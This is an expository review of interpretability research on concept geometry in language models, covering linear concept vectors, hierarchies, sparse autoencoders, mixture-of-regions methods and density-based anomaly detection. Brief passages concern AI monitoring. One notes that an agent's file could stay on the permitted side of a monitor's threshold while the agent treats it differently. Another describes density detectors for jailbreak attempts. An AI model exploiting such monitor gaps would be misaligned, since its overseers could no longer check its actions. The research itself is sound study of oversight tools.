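Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To find one for "striped", researchers feed a network pictures of stripes and some random pictures, record its internal states at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary. Researchers use it to test whether moving towards "striped" raises the network's score for "zebra", but the method does not use the boundary's position.

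In 2022, Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions, which keep the boundary between a concept's examples and counterexamples and allow it to curve. Their classifier assigns a state to the concept if the state resembles the examples more than the counterexamples. The examples can therefore form several separate groups, an idea that models based on Gaussian clusters develop further. Both methods need someone to choose the concept and supply examples.

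### A vector for "is an animal"

Park and colleagues started instead from what a concept should do to a language model's output. After the last layer, the model has an internal state ℓ. It also stores a list of numbers g(y), the unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to e^(ℓ · g(y)), so the log-odds of one word over another are

ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

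Adding a vector a to the state changes these log-odds by a · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the state was before.

Park and colleagues say that a vector a represents "animal" if adding it makes animal words more likely without changing anything else. Adding a must not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", so the dot product a · g(y) must be the same for both words, and by the same argument for all animal words. All other words must share a lower value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin.

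Park and colleagues represent a concept such as "animal" as a vector with a magnitude as well as a direction. Every animal word has the same projection b onto the unit vector in that direction, and every other word has projection 0. They set the concept vector's length to b. Any threshold between 0 and b then separates animals from everything else. They expect training to produce projections that cluster closely around 0 and b rather than match them exactly.

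For example, all mammal words could be at (1, 1), all bird words at (1, −1) and all other words at (0, 0). The vector for "animal" would then be (1, 0), because its dot product is 1 with every mammal or bird word and 0 with the rest. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" would be (1, 1) and (1, −1).

### Polytopes and right angles

Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" in this example leaves (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues prove that, under their definition, the vector for a narrower concept is always the vector for the broader one plus a step at right angles to it. If the step were not at right angles, adding the "animal" vector would also change the odds of mammals against other animals, which the definition does not allow.

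They then consider choices among alternatives, such as whether an animal is a mammal, bird, reptile or fish. They represent the choice by the convex hull of the alternatives' vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Two alternatives give a line segment, three usually give a triangle and four a tetrahedron. The polytope follows from giving each alternative a vector and requires no further assumption about the model.

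One cannot use the polytope to test whether something is an animal. In the example, it is the segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1), with all the words at its two ends.

The right angles do not make one half-space contain another either. With thresholds halfway between members and non-members, "animal" is the half-space x ≥ 0.5 and "mammal" is x + y ≥ 1. The point (0, 5) passes the test for "mammal" but fails the one for "animal". One half-space can lie inside another only if their boundaries are parallel, and a step at right angles makes the boundaries non-parallel. To guarantee that every mammal is an animal, the region for "mammal" must include only points that pass both tests.

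### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3

Most of the published tests use Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Park and colleagues first whitened the unembeddings, which means shifting and rescaling the space so that the tokens vary equally in every direction. They then took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words by looking for a direction along which those words have similar values and differ from other words.

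The theory predicts a value of 1 for a concept's members and 0 for other words. The held-out 30% of members averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the average for held-out members also fell to around 0. The vectors had therefore captured something that a concept's words have in common.

In another test, Park and colleagues added a step from "plant" to "animal" to the model's internal state. The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by almost 170. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation across reptile–mammal pairs was 1.22, enough to multiply or divide a pair's odds by 3.4. Each change in log-odds equals a dot product of stored vectors, so it can be calculated without running the model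 on a text. The test confirms that the estimated vectors have the right geometry, but does not show how earlier layers work. They report largely similar findings for LLaMA-3-8B.

### The same geometry for nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that the findings of right angles and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Right angles and polytopes also appeared when they repeated the analysis with emotions and with five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. They found the same for animal categories with random, untrained unembeddings.

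Whitening helps explain the right angles. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening can put all the word vectors at right angles to one another. Every hierarchy then passes the test, even an arbitrary one. For example, the child category could be {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent category {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. Suppose each word vector has length one and each category's vector is the average of its word vectors. The dot product of parent and child is 3 × (1/6 × 1/3) = 1/6, and the dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × (1/6 × 1/6) = 1/6. Child minus parent therefore has a dot product of zero with the parent, so the two vectors are at right angles, as predicted.

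Gemma-2B's embedding space has 2,048 dimensions, far too few for the vectors of 256,000 tokens to all be exactly at right angles to one another. But the cosine between two random directions in that space averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so most pairs of random directions are nearly at right angles.

Polytopes are even easier to obtain. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and five random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost certainly form a polytope with five corners, so five nonsense categories form one as readily as five kinds of animal.

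### New members fall outside the hull

In high dimensions, checking whether a point falls inside the polytope formed by the hull of a concept's known examples fails as a membership test. Golechha and colleagues explain that a hull with fewer corners than the space has dimensions is flat, like a triangle in a room, so a new point has practically no chance of landing on it.

Collecting more examples does not help much. Suppose a programmer collects 1,000 build files, each with an embedding of 768 coordinates that vary independently. A new build file has a 2/1,001 chance of falling outside the range of the first 1,000 on any one coordinate, so its chance of staying within the range on all 768 is (1 − 2/1,001)^768, or about 22%. The other 78% of new build files fall outside the smallest box around the examples, and therefore outside the hull, which lies within that box.

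Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi that gives a much more extreme figure for the hull itself. If points are spread evenly through a ball in 2,048 dimensions, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only after about 2^1024/2048 examples, a number with more than 300 digits. Real embeddings vary in far fewer independent ways than they have coordinates, so these calculations exaggerate the difficulty. Even so, a region for "build files" must extend well beyond the known build files, and the hull does not show how far.

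This objection is a problem for anyone who wants to use the polytope as a boundary, but it does not refute Park and colleagues' theory, because they did not propose the hull as a test for new members.

### Which controls are informative

Park replied online, apparently to an earlier version of the criticism titled *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to several in a revised version. He disputed the example of joy and sadness, which the critics had found to be at right angles even though they are opposites. Their plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. When Park estimated one, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, whereas a right angle has a cosine of 0.

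One of the new baselines replaces each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosine between "child minus parent" and "parent" then moves far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because subtracting any unrelated vector of similar length gives about the same result. For example, if the child is (0, 1) and an unrelated parent is (1, 0), "child minus parent" is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71. The cosine would therefore move far from zero even if high dimension alone explained the right angles.

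Another baseline shuffles the unembeddings. The right angles remain after shuffling, because the child concept's words are still a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines were then around −0.2 for the shuffled unembeddings but stayed close to zero for the real ones.

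If word vectors were perpendicular to one another, the cosine would be about this size. For a parent with 200 words and a child with 100, samples of 140 and 70 share 49 words on average, and the cosine is −0.24. Real words in the same concept, however, resemble one another, so the concept's vector hardly depends on which words are in the sample. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a concept's vector carries over to words left out of the estimate, but weaker evidence for an exact right angle.

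Sibling concepts, which share a parent, provide further evidence. In Gemma-2B, the vectors of siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" tend to be similar, and this similarity disappears after shuffling. High dimension cannot explain the similarity, because it tends to make unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the layout from how often words appear near each other. They find that this falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the WordNet hierarchy. In a small hierarchy of organisms, the fitted strength of association at a distance of d links is

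1.967 e^(−1.235d)

"Bird" and "fish" are two links apart, through "animal", so their association is 0.166. "Bird" and "tree" are four links apart, so their association is 0.014.

In simple word embeddings, these associations determine the dot products between words, and so the directions in which the words vary most. Among just "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", the pattern that is positive for both animals and negative for both plants has a strength of 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014, or about 2.11. The pattern that separates only "bird" from "fish" has a strength of 1.967 − 0.166, or about 1.80, so the broad division comes first. Nava and Wyart prove that for regular binary trees the most prominent divisions always appear from coarse to fine, as long as association is positive and falls with distance.

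Researchers tested the prediction on word embeddings and on Gemma-2B's unembeddings, using thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. In both cases, the main directions matched the theory much better with the original labels than with shuffled ones. The results were similar with and without whitening, so whitening can't be the source of the pattern.

Nava and Wyart also built artificial embeddings from the fitted curve alone. These reproduced the near-right angles between parents and "child minus parent", although not exactly, even without noise. The hierarchy in Gemma's geometry is therefore real, but a model could acquire it just by learning which words appear together, without a mechanism for deciding what is an animal.

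### Concepts as lists of attributes

Xiong uses half-spaces more directly. His lattice representation hypothesis combines thresholded directions with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept by a set of objects and the attributes they all share. Each attribute has its own direction and threshold, which define a half-space, and a concept is the overlap of its attributes' half-spaces. Xiong also gives a graded version, in which α sets how abruptly membership changes at a threshold. Requiring a membership of at least 0.9 instead of 0.5 moves each boundary by ln(9)/α but leaves it flat, so each attribute still defines a half-space.

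Moving the origin can often make all the thresholds zero. Suppose that one attribute requires x ≥ 2 and another requires x + y ≥ 5. Moving the origin to (2, 3) makes both thresholds zero. This always works when the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The region is then an unbounded cone.

Xiong proves that the resulting concepts form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a broadest concept contained in both and a narrowest concept containing both. The proof works for any table of objects and attributes, even a random one, so the theorem is not evidence about language models. The case for the hypothesis depends on the experiments.

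Xiong took five domains from WordNet. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a list of attributes for each domain, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs", and then labelled every object, producing about 2.7 million labels. Each object's embedding was the average of a model's final internal states over the object's synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". The threshold for an attribute was halfway between the average projections of the objects with and without it. If flying animals averaged 3 and the others averaged 1, the threshold would be 2.

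The table gives F1 scores in percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The baseline uses simple averages of embeddings instead of the fitted directions. The containment scores measure how well the method recovered WordNet's "is a" links.

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Attribute score | Baseline | Containment score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
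| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B had similar attribute scores, up to 83.2% for Gemma. On containment, the method scored lower than simple averages for plants in Mistral-7B (57.1% against 60.5%), although Xiong describes it as consistently better than the baselines. Larger LLaMA models did somewhat better on physical domains and considerably better on abstract ones.

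The attribute scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. The paper mentions a training set but doesn't describe how Xiong divided the objects. LLaMA-3.1-8B's internal states have 4,096 coordinates, so a flat boundary could fit almost any labelling of 1,009 events if the test used the same events. The score of 71.5% is well below a perfect fit, which suggests that this didn't happen but doesn't rule it out. The labels are also GPT-4o's judgements of what can fly, and because language models learn from much the same text, LLaMA's internal states may predict GPT-4o's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

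### The inclusion score

To test whether concept A lies inside concept B, Xiong first computes each concept's profile, a list of its average projections onto all the attribute directions, rescaled to length one. Write A(m) and B(m) for the entries for attribute m. The inclusion score is

Σ φ(B(m)) σ(A(m)) / Σ φ(B(m)), where φ(x) = log(1 + e^x) and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The score for A inside B is high if A has the attributes that are prominent in B. Extra attributes of A lower the score only a little, which makes it directional. For example, if the only attributes are "has feathers" and "can hunt", and the profiles are (1, 0) for "bird" and (0.6, 0.8) for "eagle", then "eagle" inside "bird" scores 0.66 and "bird" inside "eagle" scores 0.61.

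The order is right, but the score is not a strict measure of containment. "Bird" inside "bird" scores 0.65, slightly less than "eagle" inside "bird", though every concept contains itself. Each profile has length one, so no entry can exceed 1 and no score can exceed σ(1), about 0.73. The score therefore needs its own cutoff.

### Meet and join

In a lattice, the meet of two concepts is the broadest concept inside both, and their join is the narrowest concept that contains both. When concepts are defined by lists of required attributes, the meet requires every attribute on either list, and the join requires only the attributes they share. If "bird" requires wings and feathers and "bat" requires wings and fur, their meet requires wings, feathers and fur, and their join requires only wings.

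Xiong's graded formulas seem to reverse the rules for the meet and the join. They take the smaller of the two profile values for the meet and the larger for the join, although a concept that must satisfy both lists should get the larger. Even so, in tests on 200 pairs from each domain, the method ranked the correct WordNet concepts higher than the baselines did.

The examples are more convincing for joins than for meets. The join of "dog" and "wolf" brings up "predator", "animal" and "canine", which cover both. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" brings up "pony", "stallion" and "foal". These words are related to the inputs but are not in their overlap, since a pony, for example, is not a zebra. An agent that combined "old files" and "build files" in this way might get results that are related to both conditions but don't satisfy both.

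### Reading a boundary and using one

Xiong's experiments read a model's internal states without changing them, so they can show that an outside program can recover attributes with a threshold, but not that the model relies on that threshold.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested both reading and use, though for directions without thresholds. They used a linear map between layers to approximate the step from a child concept to its parent, such as from "Tokyo" to "Japan". They ran this map backwards to get a direction for each parent. They fitted the maps on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others. For example, they fitted maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

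The researchers measured reading by checking whether the direction with the largest dot product belonged to the correct parent. They measured use by changing the model's internal state. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more likely than "France".

Reading and steering scores could differ widely. For organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 on reading and 0.65 on steering, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. The directions did matter: on Llama 3.1 8B, steering with them succeeded 56% of the time across all domains, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. But in Qwen3 14B, changing much of the information that the researchers could read had little influence on the answer. A low steering score doesn't prove that the concept has no effect on the model's answer, because the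 method may have found an imperfect direction.

Even successful steering does not show that a concept has a boundary. In the final step that Park and colleagues analysed, adding the "animal" vector twice changes the log-odds by exactly twice as much as adding it once, with no jump at any threshold. The most likely word changes where two words have equal odds, but that point depends on which words are competing, as in a Voronoi tessellation.

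Earlier layers could contain real boundaries, because the layers after them can respond abruptly to a small change. Researchers could test this by moving the internal state for many animals in small steps along Xiong's direction for "can fly" and recording where the model's answer to "Can it fly?" changes. If the answers switched close to the fitted threshold, and further steps made little difference, that would be good evidence of a boundary in the model. Neither Xiong nor Sakata and colleagues report such an experiment.

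A program that monitors an agent could still use a fitted threshold, since it only has to predict membership correctly. But the agent's behaviour may depend on other information in its internal state, so a file could stay on the permitted side of the monitor's boundary while the agent treats it as something else.

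## Dividing activation space into local regions

Park et al. and Xiong started with lists of concepts, from WordNet or GPT-4o, and looked for each concept in a model. This approach cannot find concepts missing from the list. Other methods start with unlabeled activations and split them into parts, which people then interpret. The most widely used of these methods splits activations into directions, but some newer ones divide the space into regions.

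### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites every activation as a sum of a few directions, all taken from one long list. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a standard definition. The network multiplies an activation x by a matrix and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves a list of strengths z₁, z₂ and so on. It then rebuilds the activation as

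x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

where each Dᵢ is a direction of length one. Training minimises |x − x̂|² plus a penalty for using many directions at once. This is the sum from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with the directions learned from data. The list is global, meaning that the same directions have to serve for every activation, and it is usually much longer than the number of dimensions. One public sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 directions for a space of 4,096 dimensions.

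Researchers interpret a direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This works less well for concepts that lie along a curve. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Rebuilding this curve took 23 directions of a sparse autoencoder. The automatically generated labels for these directions include words beginning with "Port", terms for statistical correlation, and names connected with Norway, but none refers to rhyme.

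Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways a sparse autoencoder could represent a curve. A small group of directions could span the flat space containing it, as two directions span the plane of a circle. Alternatively, each direction could cover one short stretch of the curve, so that one responds to Wednesday and another to Thursday. In practice, they found an untidy mixture of the two. Many sets of stretches cover the same curve equally well, which may be why training the same autoencoder twice can produce different directions.

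### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replace the global list with a collection of regions, each with directions of its own. They use a statistical model from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analyzers. Each region k has a centroid μₖ, which is its centre, and a matrix Wₖ, whose columns are the main ways in which activations vary around that centre. The model treats an activation from region k as

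x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where z is a short list of numbers, ten in the main experiments. The region's density is then a Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ contains one noise variance for each dimension.

These regions can stretch along a diagonal, unlike boxes or Gaussians with one variance per dimension. Take a region in the plane with centre (10, 0), a single column (3, 3) and a noise variance of 1. Its variance is 19 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. The points (13, 3) and (13, −3) are equally far from the centre, but the density is about 5,000 times higher at the first because it lies along the diagonal.

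Keeping only ten columns also saves storage. An unrestricted covariance in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate numbers, whereas a centroid and ten columns have 45,056.

The density of the whole mixture adds up the regions,

p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ)

where N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) is the Gaussian density of region k and πₖ is the region's overall weight. Bayes' rule then gives each region's share of responsibility for an activation:

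share of region k = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x)

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per mixture. They clustered 4 million activations to get starting centroids, then adjusted the regions by gradient descent to maximize the likelihood of 100 million activations from a large text collection.

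### One concept, several regions

Some regions are narrow. One in Llama contains uses of the word "National", and its local directions separate historic registers, sports leagues and government committees. Other regions are broad, such as one for genres of fiction, whose local directions lead towards fantasy, television or detective stories. Gemma's regions are mostly narrow and depend on particular words, while Llama's are mostly broad, even with 32,000 of them. Using more regions made them narrower in both models.

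A region therefore doesn't have to match a concept that people would recognise. In one mixture, happiness and surprise have separate regions, and "emotions" covers a whole neighbourhood of regions. To measure how often neighbouring regions share a theme, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions and asked a language model how many of each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. These numbers are hard to interpret without the same count for randomly chosen regions in place of the nearest neighbours.

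A concept that spans several regions can have almost any shape. A chain of small Gaussians could follow the loop formed by the months without filling the middle, which no convex region can do. But somebody has to decide which regions belong to the concept. If "build files" covers nine regions in a mixture, the mixture does not indicate that those nine should be grouped together and a neighbouring region for build scripts left out.

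### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method, split them into parts and judged which parts made sense in context. For the mixtures, interpretable parts accounted for 96% of the total length of the parts, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. However, the test for the local part of a mixture seems easier to pass than the test for a sparse autoencoder's direction. The local part passed if an activation shared a theme with its nearest neighbours in the region, while the direction passed if an existing description fitted the text.

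The paper also reports that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in all settings, but its figures include exceptions. At layer 8 of Llama, every mixture had an error of 0.005 or less, compared with 0.023 for the sparse autoencoder. The largest mixture also did slightly better than the sparse autoencoder at layer 18 of Gemma.

In the localisation tests, a method has to find the part of a model's internal state that carries one piece of information. For example, while a model answers questions about Paris, researchers replace the part that supposedly holds the continent with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. If the method found the right part, the model should place Paris in Asia without changing its other answers. In a second task, the information is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

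The table gives accuracy in percent. PCA (principal component analysis) uses the directions in which activations vary most. DBM and DAS are supervised methods. DBM uses the benchmark's labels to select individual coordinates, and DAS uses them to learn a set of directions.

| Model | Information | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
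| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

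The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder every time and DBM in five of eight cases. However, for these tests Shafran and colleagues trained new, much smaller mixtures on the benchmark's own training prompts, then used labels to select the useful parts. The sparse autoencoders' scores come from the benchmark's published results. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the training data.

Dividing the space into regions was also unnecessary for continents, languages and countries, where a single factor analyzer for the whole space, with one centre and one set of directions, matched the mixture's scores. The regions made a large difference on answer position, where the single analyzer reached only 35.0% on Gemma and 34.8% on Llama. The centroids alone reached only 39% on Gemma, so this task required both the region and the position within it.

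Shafran and colleagues also used the centroids for steering. Steering with a sparse autoencoder adds a multiple of a direction to the model's internal state. Steering with a mixture moves the state part of the way to a centroid,

(1 − α)x + αμₖ

with α between 0 and 1. GPT-4o-mini then rated the text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the intended concept and for fluency. The median combined score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, apart from a poor result at Llama's layer 8. The averages were closer in a smaller test on one layer of Gemma, at 0.24 for the mixture and 0.195 for the sparse autoencoder, and both are low on a scale that goes up to 2. The mixtures' texts expressed the concepts more strongly but were usually a little less fluent. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either.

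In the smaller test, adding the centroid to the state as if it were a direction, instead of moving the state towards it, cut the mixture's average from 0.24 to 0.124. This is good evidence that a centroid is useful as a location.

### Assignment is not membership

The shares always add up to one, because the formula divides each region's contribution by the total. An activation far from every region therefore still gets assigned somewhere. Suppose a mixture has two regions with equal weights, and the logarithm of the density at some activation is −900 for one region and −905 for the other. The first region's share is

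1 / (1 + e^(−5)) = 0.993

and the second's is 0.007. If the two values were −9,000 and −9,005, the shares would be the same, even though both densities would be lower by a factor of e^8100. The shares depend only on the difference, so a confident assignment is compatible with two terrible fits.

Confidence in an assignment can even increase with distance from the region's centre. If two regions of equal weight lie on a line, centred at 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, the first region's share is about e^(−50) at 10, the centre of the second region, and about e^(−9950) at 1,000. The second region therefore gets a larger share of a point 990 units away than of its own centre. Classifiers that pick the highest-scoring class have the same problem.

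Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture may assign an unfamiliar activation to the nearest region even if no region fits it well, and that adding regions does not guarantee a good fit for parts of the space missing from the training data. However, the mixture would reconstruct such an activation badly and give it a low density, and both could serve as warnings.

### Density as a test for outsiders

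One could reject every activation whose density p(x) is below some cutoff. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, but researchers have tried it with similar models.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary Gaussian mixture to each of six language models' activations on harmless text. They then checked whether harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to bypass safeguards had lower density under the mixture. On the five larger models, the probability that a random unsafe example had lower density than a random safe one was between 0.86 and 0.94. With a cutoff that rejected 5% of safe examples, the mixture caught between 38% and 73% of unsafe ones. A linear classifier given labelled unsafe examples caught between 90% and 96%.

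Unfamiliar examples can also be harmless. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text absent from training and tested one of their detectors, which measures distance from the nearest cluster of safe examples. On three of the six models, the detector now ranked unsafe examples as less unusual than harmless ones more often than not. Adjusting the scores within each cluster solved most of the problem but required a few labelled examples of both harmless and unsafe text. Similarly, a density test could reject a genuine build file because its programming language is rare.

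*Hallucination as an Anomaly*, another 2026 paper, treats low density as a sign that a language model is making something up. It trains its density model on pairs of factual and hallucinated states, so it also uses labels. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of model on a billion activations. They suggest using its error to flag unusual activations but do not test this.

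A high density can also be misleading. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews work showing that the places with the highest density may contain almost none of the data. For example, a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each is densest at its centre, yet nearly all of its points lie between 61 and 67 units away, because there is far more volume at that distance. A point at the centre would pass any minimum-density test, although real data almost never fall near it. A better test would also reject unusually high densities.

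The density p(x) measures whether an activation resembles anything in the training text, so it is the wrong density for testing membership in a particular concept. A holiday photograph's file name may be as typical of that text as a build file's. A test for "build file" would need the density of only the regions that make up the concept, and someone would have to choose those regions and a cutoff.

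### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

The regions are Gaussian because the statistician chose to fit that shape. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers themselves produce convex regions. They studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images.

The argument starts from attention. An attention head takes a list of vectors, one for each token, and outputs a weighted average of them. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of the vectors. A transformer layer has several heads. It applies a linear transformation to each head's output and adds the results. The Minkowski sum of two regions is the set of all sums of a point from one region and a point from the other.

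For example, let one head produce any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and another any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The Minkowski sum of these segments is the rectangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 2). The Minkowski sum of any convex polytopes is also a convex polytope.

The Minkowski representation hypothesis holds that a layer's whole activation space is built from polytopes, whose corners are called archetypes. Each activation is a sum of points from a few polytopes, one point from each, and each point is a weighted average of its polytope's archetypes. The activation for a patch of a rabbit's fur might combine a point near "rabbit" in a polytope of animals, one near "brown" in a polytope of colours and one near "fluffy" in a polytope of textures. Fel and colleagues present this as a version of Gärdenfors's theory in which archetypes serve as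 prototypes and concepts are bounded regions around them.

The proof about attention is sound, but it applies to any attention layer, including one with random weights, so it cannot show what a network has learned. The same is true of the convex classes at the last layer of a classifier. The proof also covers only the output of attention and the linear steps after it, while a transformer adds that output to the state from earlier layers and passes the result through nonlinear layers. Experiments are needed to show whether the corners correspond to concepts such as "rabbit" or "brown", because the proof does not establish this.

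Fel and colleagues report three results, which they call preliminary. In one, they rebuilt the tokens of an image as weighted averages of a few archetypes, which were themselves weighted averages of tokens. Ten archetypes per image matched or beat a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions. This is impressive because, in high dimensions, few points fall within the convex hull of a small sample. But they fitted the archetypes separately to each image, which has only 261 tokens, whereas the sparse autoencoder used one dictionary for 1.4 million images.

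In another experiment, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together, as expected if they belonged to separate polytopes. The remaining experiment concerned the straight lines between tokens.

### Straight lines that leave the data

Fel and colleagues drew a straight line from one token's activation to another's and measured how far points along it were from the nearest real activation. The line soon moved away from the real activations. But the shortest path along links between neighbouring tokens, like the paths in Tětková and colleagues' graph convexity, stayed close to them throughout.

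Fel and colleagues take this result as support for their hypothesis, but the support is weak. A route that follows links between real tokens stays near real tokens whatever the shape of the data. A Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different images use different polytopes, so that the data fill a union of convex pieces. They allow for this, but a mixture of Gaussians or a curve would explain the result equally well.

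Steering can go wrong when it moves activations away from the data. In Goodfire's model of a car in a valley, steering along straight paths produced garbled pictures. Some of these paths also crossed the curve at an unrelated point, and the car jumped to the corresponding position. In language models, adding a large multiple of a direction often makes the text repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues' model can repair some of this damage. They mix a steered activation with an equal part of random noise, and the model removes the noise in 20 steps, which moves the activation back towards realistic ones. This made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept.

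Moving towards a centroid also follows a straight line, so it can cross empty space, which may be why steering with mixtures reduced fluency somewhat. The best direction can also depend on the starting point. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided activations into clusters, calculated a steering direction for each, and found that these directions differed considerably from the one calculated for all the activations together.

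### Different parts can make the same whole

Even if the Minkowski representation hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer don't reveal which polytopes produced them. Fel and colleagues prove that the decomposition is generally not unique. A hexagon is enough to show this. Take the one with corners at

(0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1)

The hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three segments, which run from the origin to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It is also the sum of two triangles, one with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the other with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first decomposition suggests three concepts with two extremes each, and the second suggests two concepts with three extremes each. Somebody who sees only the hexagon can't tell which decomposition is right.

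In any direction, a Minkowski sum extends as far as its parts do combined. Data from the layer determine this total for every direction, but there are usually many ways to divide each total among the parts. Fel and colleagues suggest also looking at attention weights and earlier layers, which record how the network assembled the sum.

The parts of a mixture of factor analyzers are not uniquely determined either. Rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves a region's density unchanged, so only the subspace they span is meaningful. The regions also depend on where training starts: the average distance between the final centroids was 72, 108 or 144, depending on which of three methods was used to choose the starting centroids. A border between "build files" and "build scripts" may therefore reflect the fitting procedure more than the language model.

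### The case for keeping directions

Directions are much simpler than local regions. Testing an activation against a direction takes one dot product and a threshold, and the test is easy to explain. Goodfire, which argues strongly for curved representations, still calls linear models "surprisingly powerful".

They have also passed causal tests. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) built directions for 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. The study projected 360 words onto each direction and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the correlations were all above 0.3, and the best exceeded 0.8.

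They then shifted a word's internal state along one direction and asked the model about a different scale. Shifting "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to call it soft. This side effect tended to be larger when the two directions had higher cosine similarity. All the effects were weaker in the larger model.

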